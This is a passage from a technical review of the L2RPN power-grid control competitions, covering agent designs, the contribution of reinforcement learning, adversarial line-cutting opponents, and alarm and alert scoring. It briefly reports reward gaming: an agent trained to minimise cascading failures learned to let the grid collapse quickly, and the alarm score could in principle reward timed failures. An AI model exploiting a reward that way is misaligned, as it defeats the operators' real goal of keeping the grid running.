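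Marot and colleagues report that the top three teams were all stuck at about 45 points by the middle of the competition. Ten days before the end, Baidu's team introduced evolutionary training, which raised its score by about 10 points. This was the largest gain that anyone in the 2020 edition credited to a better learning method. Baidu finished with 59.26 on the robustness track, where no other team scored above 47. Evolutionary training may not explain all of Baidu's lead, however, because its agent could also use some hand-picked redispatch actions and the runner-up's agent could not.

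### Huawei: expert, imitator, trained agent

Huawei's team, which came second on the robustness track, built its agent in four stages, to which it gave school-like names. Lehna and colleagues took the 2023 version of their own agent from it and describe the stages in detail:

1. The *Teacher* builds the library. It simulates all 66,918 actions whenever the highest loading passes 0.925, and the team kept 208 of the actions it chose most often. Of these, 62 came from practice runs in which the Teacher deliberately cut lines.
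2. The *Tutor* is a complete rule-based agent. Above a loading of 0.9, it simulates the library and plays the action that leaves the lowest maximum loading. It also records what it saw and what it did.
3. The *Junior* is a neural network that learns from those records to predict the Tutor's choice. It gets the exact action right about 37 per cent of the time, but the Tutor's choice is among its top 20 in 92 per cent of cases.
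4. The *Senior* starts as a copy of the Junior and improves by reinforcement learning. During operation, it sorts the actions by probability and simulates them in that order until it finds one that will do.

The Senior learns through *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO is the most common algorithm in van der Sar and colleagues' survey, used by 11 of the 26 agents.

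Each stage of Huawei's design can run a grid by itself, so comparing the stages' scores shows what learning contributed. Marot and colleagues put the rule-based expert at 40 to 45 points, the imitator at 40 and the trained agent close to 50. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points to the imitator's score, which put the agent 5 to 10 points above the expert. The agent scored 46.89 in the final test.

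The two finalists that van der Sar and colleagues name for the 2023 Paris-region edition both used versions of this design. LJN's team built its library with three Teachers: one for ordinary overloads, one for the aftermath of a line loss, and one that looked for actions that would leave the grid able to survive such a loss. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes a similar sequence for the company's agent. Both teams added a mathematical optimiser that adjusts generation when switching is not enough.

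Van der Sar and colleagues rank LJN first and Artelys second, but Artelys reports that its own agent came first on the private leaderboard. For the part of the score that measures operating cost and blackouts, Artelys reports similar scores for the top three agents, with 61.52 for its own and 61.93 and 59.44 for the next two.

### AlphaZero-style tree search

The winning entry in the 2022 WCCI edition adapted AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess and Go, for power grids. AlphaZero combines a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates an action, then possible follow-ups to it, and so on. Tree search can therefore find actions that look mediocre now but allow a much better one later. Ordinary forward simulation misses these because it covers only one step.

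*Learning to Run Power Networks* explains how the adaptation works. Each node of the tree is a state in which a line has passed the activation threshold. Between nodes, the agent does nothing. At each node, the search follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward of action *a* so far in the search, *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the policy network gives it, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the node, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The first term favours actions with a high average reward, while the second favours actions that the network gives a high probability and the search has seldom tried. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

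After up to 250 simulations, the search chooses the branch that kept the grid running longest, and that branch's first action becomes a training example for the network. The network learns to predict the action the search would choose, and a better network should make the next search more efficient.

The team that won in 2022 had come third in 2021 with a similar agent that searched the full set of actions. For 2022, the team used brute force to cut the set to 2,000 actions and added a redispatch optimiser, which the agent used only when no topology action could clear the overload. Lehna and colleagues (2023) note that the agent, using only topology actions, matched agents that could also redispatch.

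*Learning to Run Power Networks* tests a tree-search agent on the 14-substation grid, in four-week episodes. The best version survived an average of 98.43 per cent of the steps, compared with 91.80 per cent for a heavily tuned PPO agent and 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. These are peak results from training, so they somewhat overstate the performance of both trained agents. The tree-search agent also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for PPO.

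Most of the new agent's lead over PPO came from a change in the reward. With the 2022 winner's reward, which penalises high loadings and disconnected lines, the agent survived 92.83 per cent of the steps. Replacing that reward with one point for every step survived produced the rest of the improvement. A likely reason is that some good plans involve a brief overload, and a reward that penalises overloads steers the search away from those plans.

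The neural network made surprisingly little difference. A search that ignored the network's probabilities and had no learned estimate of value reached 7,220 of the 8,064 steps. A search guided by the network, with a hand-written estimate of value, reached 7,250 but took much longer to train. The search learned fastest with all 203 distinct actions in the library, and more slowly with the 82 left by a filter meant to keep only arrangements that could tolerate a line loss.

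### What learning added to the scores

Rule-based agents have done well throughout the series. On the adaptability track in 2020, an agent that simulated an ordered list of 200 actions came second, with 49.32 points to Baidu's 51.06. It apparently came from Huawei too, because Marot and colleagues list the same four organisations in the same order on both tracks. Another rule-based agent came fifth on the robustness track. In 2021, the second-placed team took Huawei's 208 actions and played whichever did best in simulation.

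In 2022, neither the second-placed nor the third-placed entry used a learned policy. The third-placed team didn't split substations. It picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and used the combination that lowered the highest loading most. The 2026 entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues continues this approach.

Lehna and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the contribution of learning directly. They first improved Huawei's rule-based Tutor in two ways. One was to add 300 actions to the library and prefer those that would leave the grid safe after a further line loss. For each action *a*, the agent simulates the loss of each line *l* in a chosen set and records the highest loading anywhere on the grid. It then plays

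$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_l \; \rho_{\max}(a, l)$$

which is the action whose worst case is least bad. The other improvement was the rule for returning to the reference topology.

The original Tutor averaged 38.44 points over 30 repetitions of the 2020 robustness test. The new actions raised this to 41.88, and then adding the return rule raised it to 48.90. A Senior trained by reinforcement learning, with the same library and return rule, averaged 49.12, but the 0.22-point difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.85). The return rule alone added 7 points, about as much as reinforcement learning had added to Huawei's original expert.

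The trained agent's one clear advantage was speed. It usually found an acceptable action near the top of its ranking, while the rule-based agent had to simulate most of its library. Under a strict time limit, or with a much larger library, this could determine whether an agent can finish.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, go further and replace most of the simulation with a learned prediction. They train a graph neural network on simulator output to predict the highest loading that each action would leave one step later. When a line nears its limit, the agent keeps the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predictions, depending on the grid. It then combines each prediction with the score from a policy trained by PPO:

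$$\text{score}(a) = \ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat\rho(a)$$

where ℓ(*a*) is the policy's own score for the action, *ρ̂*(*a*) is the predicted loading, and *β* and *τ* control how much the prediction counts.

On the 14-substation grid, this agent survived all 2,017 steps of every test week, and so did an exhaustive agent that simulated every action. PPO alone averaged 1,679 steps. On the 36-substation grid, this agent earned 95 per cent of the exhaustive agent's reward and took 0.9 milliseconds per step. The exhaustive agent took 184 milliseconds per step, far over the 2020 challenge's time limit.

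The 118-substation grid was much harder. PPO alone lasted 113 steps, the new agent 435, and a version of LJN restricted to topology actions 718. Dogoulis and Cordy limited their agent to one action per step instead of one per region, which partly explains why it trailed LJN. They tested on only five weeks per grid, too few to rank agents with similar results.

| Comparison | Rules, simulation or search alone | With a learned policy |
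|---|---|---|
| Huawei's agent, 2020 (score) | 40–45 | close to 50 |
| Top two on the adaptability track, 2020 (score) | 49.32 | 51.06 |
| Lehna and colleagues' improved agents, 2023 (score) | 48.90 | 49.12 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy, 36 substations, 2026 (reward) | 158,549 | 149,963 |
| Tree search, 14 substations, 2026 (steps out of 8,064) | 7,220 | 7,250 |

Agents that learn from rewards also seem to need expert demonstrations to start from. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 20 lines on the 14-substation grid its own learning agent, with a manager to choose which one acts. They first trained all of them on demonstrations from a simulation-based expert. Without the demonstrations, the agents survived an average of 1,985 of 8,064 steps on the ten validation episodes. A version with the demonstrations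 but without another aid, extra rewards for progress, averaged 5,667. The agents trained without demonstrations might have caught up with more training time, but within the time available most of the agents' skill came from the expert.

Some researchers have dropped reinforcement learning altogether. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Hassouna and colleagues that trains a neural network on simulated loadings for all the actions, not just on the expert's preferred action. On the 118-substation grid, it outperformed the best reinforcement learning agents.

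### What the agents did on the grid

Marot and colleagues examined the moves of the three best agents on the robustness track in 2020. The third, from State Grid of China, estimated the value of each action with a form of Q-learning. Across the 24 test weeks, the agents made the following use of substation reconfigurations:

| | Baidu | Huawei | State Grid of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfigurations | 299 | 173 | 296 |
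| Substations used | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Longest run of consecutive moves | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The first row probably counts moves made, not different arrangements. If so, Baidu and State Grid made about 12 moves a week and Huawei made 7, out of more than 2,000 opportunities.

All three agents made heavy use of the same three hub substations. Some other substations were important for only two of the agents, and Baidu's and Huawei's agents each used a few that the others did not. In more than 70 per cent of cases, an agent made one move and then went back to doing nothing; for Huawei's agent, the figure was over 80 per cent. Baidu's agent made two or three moves in a row in more than 20 per cent of cases, and the longest run by State Grid's agent changed seven different substations.

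One-step simulation can't plan the longer runs. Marot and colleagues think the ability to plan sequences, together with a robust library, made the biggest difference between teams. But the agent with the longest runs came third, so length alone was no advantage. None of the agents earned any of the 20 points available each week for cutting operating costs, so what they had learned was how to keep the grid running.

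Lehna and colleagues (2023) found the same three hubs in one randomly chosen run of their agents. The original Tutor made over 80 per cent of its moves at five substations, including about a quarter of all moves at one hub. When the researchers added the 300 new actions, the moves spread out and a different hub was used most. The grid had not changed, so which substations an agent uses most depends partly on its action library.

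The trained agent and the improved rule-based agent, which shared a library, also tended to send power away from the busiest hub by different routes. The trained agent favoured the north-east, while the rule-based agent favoured the south-east and north-west. They scored almost the same, so there was probably no single correct response.

The target topologies in *HUGO* show a similar concentration on the larger 2022 grid. Most of the agent's 50 most-used topologies differ from the reference topology at only one or two substations, and one substation appears in 13 of them. A few differ at more substations, including the second most used, which differs at four.

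Agents on small grids need even fewer actions. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 agent that completed 96.5 per cent of week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid by acting at only three substations. Another agent, from 2022, had a library of nine actions and survived an average of 82 per cent of a four-week episode.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

It is hard to tell why a neural network with thousands of parameters picks an action. One remedy is *policy distillation*, which trains a simpler model to copy the network's choices. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a PPO agent on the 14-substation grid and recorded its choices in states where at least one line's loading was above 0.85. They then fitted a decision tree to these records. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action,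 with at most 100 possible endings.

The original agent used 149 of its 219 actions in these stressed states, but two dominated: one arrangement of substation 8, chosen about 2,700 times, and one arrangement of substation 3, chosen about 1,540 times. Both substations are among the three that the 2021 agent relied on, although the two agents ran on slightly different versions of the grid. Two separately trained agents settled on the same substations, which suggests that the preference comes from the grid.

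The tree picked the network's most probable action 78.3 per cent of the time, and one of its top three 99.9 per cent of the time. It also did better than the network it copied:

| Agent | Three-week episodes completed, out of 100 | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| PPO network | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |

The tree can outperform the network it copies because it always gives the same answer to the same state, while the network picks actions at random according to its probabilities. Dmitruka and Freivalds also point out that the network had not finished learning. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the tree's rules reflect the grid more accurately. Still, a short set of rules, most leading to one of two moves, was enough to run this grid for three weeks in more than half of the episodes.

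Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled one input at a time and measured how much this disturbed each model, to see which information drove its choices. The network depended mostly on line loadings, especially that of one line. The tree depended mostly on which busbar each element was already on, and its first test checks the busbar of one element. A rule such as "if this element is still on the first busbar, make the usual split" works as long as the usual split is right, but it could fail badly when the same topology occurs with a different pattern of demand. In one episode, the tree let a line's loading rise briefly above 1.2.

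The difference between the two models may be smaller than it looks. Busbar positions affect line loadings, so the two kinds of input carry overlapping information, which makes shuffling an unreliable test of how much each one matters. The tree-search agents in *Learning to Run Power Networks* learned fastest when given only the line loadings. Either kind of information seems to be enough on a grid this small.

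### Knowledge of leverage, or a shortlist and a simulator

Most of what these agents achieve comes from a good shortlist of switching actions and a simulator. The shortlist contains information about which actions have a large effect on the grid, but the designers obtained most of that information by brute-force search before any learning began. They could see it in the shortlist without examining the neural network.

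The library also captures only one kind of leverage, because the brute-force search rewards an action only for lowering the highest loading. An action that shifts flows all over the grid gets no credit unless it relieves the most heavily loaded line, while a small change in the right place can rank near the top. The search also simulates thousands of harmful actions, some of which must have a great deal of leverage, but the library doesn't record them.

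Similarly, hubs may be popular partly because a substation with more lines has more possible arrangements, so it is likely to supply more of the winning arrangements even if none of them is special. The number of arrangements can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, nearly 98 per cent of the moves on the 36-substation grid would be at one hub, but the agents spread theirs over 16 to 20 substations.

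Huawei's imitation network could usually narrow the library to a tenth of its actions and still include the best one for the current state of the grid, so it must have learned something about how an action's effect depends on demand and on which lines are in service. But its first choice was wrong more than half the time, so the agent still needed the simulator.

KAIST's win is the best evidence that an agent can learn enough to manage without a simulator, at least on a grid with 36 substations. On 118 substations, the PPO agent that Dogoulis and Cordy tested without a simulator failed within ten hours of simulated time. But that agent also had to choose among all 73,357 actions instead of a shortlist, so either the missing simulator or the missing shortlist could explain the failure.

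Baidu's 10-point gain is harder to explain away. Its team trained the network on how long whole runs lasted, so it could learn to prefer actions that help later, a benefit one-step simulation cannot detect. But some of the gain may come simply from learning to avoid topologies that are hard to get out of. Lehna and colleagues' rule-based agent caught up with a trained one largely by undoing old switching actions once the danger had passed. Nobody has tested Baidu's agent with a rule like that in place of its evolved policy, which would show how much of the gain came from foresight.

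## What do agents learn from an opponent that cuts lines?

Baidu, Huawei and State Grid of China built their 2020 agents for a contest in which a program cut one line a day. Human operators satisfy the N-1 rule by simulating possible losses hours ahead, but repeating this for every line at every step takes too much computation. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) therefore proposed exposing agents to cuts during training, so that they would learn to keep the grid ready without running those simulations in operation. The contest agents learned to cope with cuts, but most seem to have done so by recovering afterwards, and only Baidu's was clearly better prepared before a cut.

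### The 2020 opponent

The opponent could cut ten of the grid's 59 lines. All ten also went out of service for maintenance at times, so agents already had to manage without them. Once in every 24-hour period, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of the ten, and the agent could not reconnect it for four hours. The chance of choosing line *i* was

$$p_i = \frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j}$$

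where *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the line's loading at that moment and *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is its average loading. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, a page of the platform's documentation, lists averages between 0.2 and 0.6. A line at 0.4 that usually runs at 0.2 has a weight of 2, while a line at 0.6 that usually runs at 0.45 has a weight of 1.33. The opponent is therefore more likely to cut the first line, even though its loading is lower.

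This rule is a compromise between two aims. Omnes and colleagues wanted the cuts to be dangerous, but also wanted them spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, for realism and so that entrants could not easily predict them. They wrote the ideal opponent as the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t + \mu \max_{i,j}|n_i - n_j|\right]$$

where *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's reward at step *t*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of times the opponent has cut line *i*, and *μ* sets how much evenness counts. An attacker that cared only about damage would probably keep returning to a few lines. In the rule for *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the loading favours lines under stress, and dividing by the average stops the busiest lines from taking most of the cuts.

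This opponent is far from an optimal attacker because it never calculates what a cut would do. The rule divides a line's loading by its own average, which cancels out the thermal limit and leaves only the current relative to its usual level. The rule does not include the spare capacity on other lines, which largely determines whether a cut is dangerous. At the hub with two lines to a town, X and Y always carry equal currents while the hub is joined, so this opponent would cut each half the time, although in the quiet hour only the loss of X blacks out the town. The opponent also attacks at random times and does not consider how the agent is likely to respond.

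The organisers limited the opponent on purpose. An unrestricted opponent could end the game by cutting every line to one load, so Grid2Op gives it a budget, which in the 2020 settings grows just fast enough to allow one four-hour cut a day. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent instead, but they would have needed reliable and varied agents for it to train against. Other researchers have since trained attackers by reinforcement learning. An agent that could withstand the optimal opponent could withstand any other under the same rules, but one that survives the 2020 opponent may still fail against others.

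### Agents from both 2020 rounds, with and without attacks

The earlier WCCI round used the same grid without an opponent, so Omnes and colleagues could run agents from both rounds in both settings:

| Agent | Round it came from | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | With opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | With opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China | With opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
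| A top agent from the WCCI round | Without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lines | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Does nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agents from the round with an opponent scored between 45 and 61 under attack, compared with 19 for the earlier agent. They also outscored the earlier agent without attacks, so becoming more robust had not obviously made them worse at ordinary operation. State Grid's agent still scored almost 29 points lower with attacks than without them. It had the highest score without attacks because it kept energy losses low, even though it failed one scenario.

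Attacks probably hurt the agents more than the drops in score suggest. In each setting, a score of zero is what the agent that does nothing would get. That agent presumably fails sooner under attack, so surviving for a given time would earn more points there than in the setting without attacks.

Whether the opponent caused the difference between the two groups is much less clear. Omnes and colleagues tested only one strong agent from the earlier round and say that this is too few for a firm conclusion. Marot and colleagues add that this agent also came from Baidu. The table therefore compares Baidu's early work with its later work, which benefited from evolutionary training. KAIST's agent, which won the earlier round, is not in the table. The later agents may differ because they learned from the opponent or because their teams built better agents.

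### Training the same agent with and without an opponent

A fairer test trains the same kind of agent both ways. Van der Sar and colleagues did this with PPO on the 14-substation grid, using five training runs for each version and four-week episodes:

| Agent | Episodes completed, no attacks | Steps survived, no attacks | Steps survived, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained without an opponent | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
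| PPO trained with an opponent | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Simulates every action | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |

Training with the opponent helped the agent survive about seven hours longer under attack, but made it perform much worse when it was not under attack. The rule of reconnecting lines mattered more. When van der Sar and colleagues switched that rule off for the test, survival under attack fell from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent for the agent trained without an opponent, and from 5.7 to 2.5 per cent for the agent trained with one.

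The two versions used different training settings, so the comparison is imperfect. The opponent was also so harsh that no agent in the table completed an episode under attack. Van der Sar and colleagues note that another group found the grid almost impossible to run without certain lines, and suggest repeating the test with a milder opponent.

On a much smaller grid, with five substations, training against an opponent sped up learning. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) counted the training steps an agent needed before it could complete a given attack-free week and never fail it again. On two weeks kept out of training, the version that represented each grid element as a node in a graph needed about 0.1 million steps with an opponent and 1.5 million without one. The spread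 of the results suggests that one of the five runs without an opponent never settled and that the other four needed roughly half a million steps, still far more than with an opponent.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues had only 18 weeks of supply and demand to train on, and they describe opponents as a way to add variety to such fixed data. That variety may explain most of the benefit. Each cut puts the agent in a state it would not otherwise have met, and practice in unfamiliar states can improve ordinary operation even if the agent learns nothing about which cuts are worst. But the agent has little to learn from cuts so severe that almost nothing it does makes a difference, as may have happened on the 14-substation grid.

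### The N-1 reward

Competition scores don't show whether an agent was ready for a cut or rescued the grid afterwards. To measure readiness alone, Omnes and colleagues designed the *N-1 reward*, which they used to evaluate finished agents, not to train them. At every step, a program simulates the loss of each of the ten attackable lines before the agent has a chance to respond. A loss scores 1 if it causes no overload and 0 if it causes any. The program then sorts the scores from worst to best, *S*<sub>(1)</sub> to *S*<sub>(10)</sub>, and adds them up with falling weights:

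$$R^{\text{N-1}} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,S_{(j)}, \qquad w_j = e^{-\lambda (j-1)/9}$$

Earlier measures counted either all losses equally or only the worst one. The constant *λ* allows anything in between, and Omnes and colleagues set it so that the worst fifth of the lines, here two out of ten, get 95 per cent of the weight. *λ* is then about 13.5, and each weight is about 22 per cent of the one before.

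Since every score is 0 or 1, the reward depends only on how many of the cuts are dangerous. If none are, the agent receives the full reward. One dangerous cut reduces the reward to 22 per cent of that, two to 5 per cent and three to about 1 per cent. An agent that reduces the number of dangerous cuts from six to three therefore gains almost no reward. A slight overload that an agent could easily clear also counts the same as one that would start a cascade.

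Omnes and colleagues ran the agents through the 24 test weeks with no opponent and averaged the reward. Baidu's agent was clearly ahead in almost every week. Huawei's and State Grid's agents did about as well as the baseline that only reconnects lines, although under attack they had scored four or five times as many points as it did. No agent stayed well prepared through the weeks with the highest demand.

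Omnes and colleagues do not explain how they count the hours after a blackout in the average. If they leave those hours out, the baseline could look better than it is, because its average would cover mainly the easier hours before it failed.

The agent from the round without an opponent did slightly worse than all the others, including the baseline, in almost every week. It may have learned to make splits like the one at the hub, which lower the loadings but reduce redundancy, while the reconnecting baseline never splits anything. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one agent and the gap is small.

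### Preventive and corrective skill

An agent uses *preventive* skill to keep the grid in a state where cutting a line would do no harm, and *corrective* skill to repair the damage after a cut. The N-1 reward measures only preventive skill. Omnes and colleagues think the Huawei and State Grid agents got their high scores mainly through corrective skill, but they left measuring it to later work.

Baidu's agent was also good at corrective action. Marot and colleagues describe a simulated December morning when the opponent cut a high-voltage line that supplied one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines and overloaded some of them, while demand kept rising until ten o'clock. Over the four hours of the cut, the agent took 20 actions at seven substations, some in sequences of three to five. It was the only top agent to survive this attack. Marot and colleagues call some of the sequences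 superhuman, because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. However, the agent failed after a later cut that the researchers think a human could probably have handled.

An agent can do all this without knowing beforehand that the cut would be dangerous. Once a line is out, the agent can see the new loadings and test possible remedies by simulating them. To respond well, it therefore needs to know which actions help in a damaged grid, but not which line an attacker should choose.

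Activation thresholds also give most agents little chance to prepare. In the quiet hour at the hub, the highest loading is 0.75, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would not act, even though losing X would black out the town. Lowering the threshold so that agents could act earlier did not help in van der Sar and colleagues' tests. Agents trained with an opponent survived 7.0 per cent of the steps under attack with a threshold of 0.99, but only 1.7 per cent with a threshold of 0.8. These agents apparently did not use the extra chances to prepare the grid.

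Marot and colleagues report that all the teams in the 2020 NeurIPS edition used such a threshold. Baidu's preventive advantage therefore probably comes from the state its agent leaves the grid in after dealing with an overload. This would be a real improvement on the baseline, and it suggests that training led the agent to make choices that left cuts less dangerous.

The agent may still not be able to tell a dangerous cut from a harmless one. Omnes and colleagues found that cutting any of the ten attackable lines was less likely to cause an overload with this agent than with the reconnecting baseline. They took this as a sign that the agent was robust across the whole grid. But a general habit, such as leaving more spare capacity everywhere, could produce the same pattern even if the agent hadn't learned which lines matter most. And even if it did learn something specific about those ten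 lines, the opponent never cut the other 49.

### Preventive skill from simulation

Agents can also prepare for cuts by simulating them, as Lehna and colleagues did when they added actions that would keep the grid safe after a further line loss. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) presents an agent in which a neural network shortlists ten actions. A simulator then tests each action against the loss of single lines, and the agent takes the one whose worst case is least severe. If every action could lead to an overload after some line loss, the agent takes the one that gives the lowest loadings when no further line is lost.

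The researchers left one line out of these tests because losing it always starts a cascade within three steps. Including it would have given every action a bad worst case and made the comparison useless. The agent therefore prepares for many cuts but not for one of the most damaging. It did not need to learn about that line, which the designers knew about from earlier work.

Preparing for cuts also requires different behaviour from repairing the damage. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) compares a "greedy" rule-based program with one that looks for topologies that can withstand the loss of any one line. The second program took 51,716 actions, about twice as many as the greedy one, and followed 36 per cent of them with another action, compared with 7.5 per cent for the greedy program. Its designers built it for a grid with every line in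 service, so they replaced it with the greedy program during unplanned outages.

### Later opponents

Most later opponents are more varied than the 2020 one, but not much more sophisticated. *RL2Grid* uses random line outages. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) randomly cuts lines from a fixed set, with a pause between attacks.

Grid2Op also includes an opponent whose attacks are harder to time. The 2020 opponent cut one line per 24-hour period, so an agent that had just been attacked could expect a break before the next cut. The newer opponent is equally likely to attack at every step when no attack is under way, and its cuts vary in duration. Another version puts a separate opponent in each region, so several lines can be out at once.

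*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) uses a much harsher test, raising demand on the 14-substation grid by 25 per cent and letting the opponent cut every highly loaded line at every step. The agent has two PPO policies, a general one for ordinary conditions and a critical one that takes over when any line's loading passes a threshold. Each test started with between one and five lines already out. With one line out, the agent's average survival score was 95.10, compared with 70.20 for a grid with no agent. With five lines out, the agent scored 99.11 and the grid with no agent scored 0.93.

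These results are difficult to interpret. The agent did better with five of the 20 lines missing than with one, although losing five lines will often leave a load with no supply. Under its published rule, the opponent also cuts every line it can attack when no line is highly loaded, which in this study means every line in the grid. An opponent that followed this rule literally would cause an immediate blackout, so the one used in the experiments was presumably milder. The study compared the agent only with having no agent. A baseline that reconnects lines would have been much more informative, because much of the agent's success may come from undoing the cuts.

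Peter and Korkali also trained an agent mainly to minimise cascading failures. It often let one catastrophic failure bring the grid down quickly, which kept the count low because further failures had no time to accumulate. The agent learned this from a badly chosen reward, and could have learned it without an opponent.

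## Can agents say in advance which line losses they would not survive?

Two editions of L2RPN directly tested whether agents can tell a dangerous line cut from a harmless one by making them give warnings in advance. In 2021, agents had to raise an *alarm* when they expected a blackout. In 2023, they had to raise an *alert* on each line whose loss they did not expect to survive.

The two best agents of 2021 gave useful warning of just over half their blackouts but almost always named the wrong part of the grid. Scores from 2023 look better but are harder to interpret. Where the teams' methods are known, the warnings came mostly from rules and simulation.

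### The 2021 alarm

In a presentation on the 2021 edition, Marot (2022) argued that operators could trust an agent that was merely good if it warned them when it might fail. The organisers divided the 36-substation grid into three zones, and an agent raising an alarm had to name the zone where the failure would occur. No simulated operator responded to the alarms, so they affected only the score.

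To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave each agent an *attention budget*, which represented the operator's patience. Each alarm used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three, so an agent could raise three alarms in quick succession but only about ten a week in the long run.

An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues considered anything later useless to an operator who still had to study the problem, and anything earlier too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. A completed week earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. A blackout with a valid alarm earned

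$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{d - 35}{25}\right)^2\right) \times F$$

where *d* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and *F* is 1 for the right zone and about 2/3 for a wrong one. The paper prints this formula without the square, but only the squared version reproduces the scores it reports. An alarm 20 minutes ahead was therefore worth 64 points with the right zone and 43 with a wrong one. If an agent raised several valid alarms, the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and operating cost made up the rest.

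An agent earned as much for a perfectly timed alarm as for surviving the week, so it could in principle have gained by letting the grid fail at the right time after an alarm. Marot and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks that the two best agents failed.

### Right about when, wrong about where

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. Each failed the other eight, and seven of those weeks were the same for both.

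| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts | 8 | 8 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Best valid alarm named the right zone | 1 | 0 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong zone, judging by the reductions in their scores. Picking one of the three zones at random would have been right about three times in nine. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but they give no reason to think that either agent could predict where the grid would fail.

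The alarms still earned a lot of points. An agent that completed the same number of weeks without raising an alarm would have averaged zero on this part of the score. By the same calculation, Xd_silly averaged about 55 and SupremaciaChina about 41. But at the rates in the table, they raised roughly 80 and 105 alarms over the whole test, in which each had eight blackouts.

Some of the good timing was also luck. In two of the weeks that both agents failed, they had been raising alarms until their budgets ran out, and their last alarms happened to come 35 to 45 minutes before the collapse. Four of the nine valid alarms came from these two weeks. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have raised another alarm if they had had any budget left.

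Both agents raised an alarm before each of their blackouts, including the seven for which they got no credit. In six of those seven, the alarm came only ten minutes ahead, and in the other, 75 minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues report that the late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line. An overloaded line trips after about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits until a line is lost before raising an alarm has almost no time left.

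To do better, an agent would have had to raise the alarm before the opponent cut the line. The 2021 opponent attacked at random times, about once a day, so an agent could not have predicted the next attack from knowledge of the grid. The alarm therefore tested both whether an agent could recognise a fragile grid and whether it could guess when the opponent would attack.

### What triggered the alarms

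Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines. It used these predictions to search for sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the best candidates. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear an existing overload, and never within three steps of the previous alarm. This is a sensible test of the agent's limits, because it depends on what the agent can repair as well as on the state of the grid. But the search began only after an overload had appeared, and it did not allow for further line cuts.

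SupremaciaChina relied on rules that checked for overloads and disconnected lines. It also had a separate trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and could trigger one when the estimate passed 70 per cent. Adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points on validation scenarios. This is the clearest case in the 2021 results of learning helping an agent forecast failure, though the gain was small and the model was not the policy that ran the grid.

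Marot and colleagues then tested two alarm rules of their own. The basic rule raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. The extended rule also simulated the loss of each attackable line, much as the N-1 reward does, and raised an alarm if the predicted loading passed a threshold. They attached both rules to an agent that does nothing and to an expert agent that simulates many actions. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, so every scenario offered a blackout to predict:

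| Controller | Valid alarms, basic rule | Valid alarms, extended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulation-based expert | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Simulating line losses predicted most of the passive agent's blackouts but only about half of the expert's. If an agent never reacts, any loss that starts a cascade causes a blackout, and a power-flow model can find such losses. A skilled agent survives many of them, so the same simulation produces false alarms that use up the alarm budget. The blackouts it still suffers tend to have more complicated causes. As a controller improves, a list of critical lines therefore becomes a worse guide to the losses the controller cannot handle.

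### What a 2023 alert asserts

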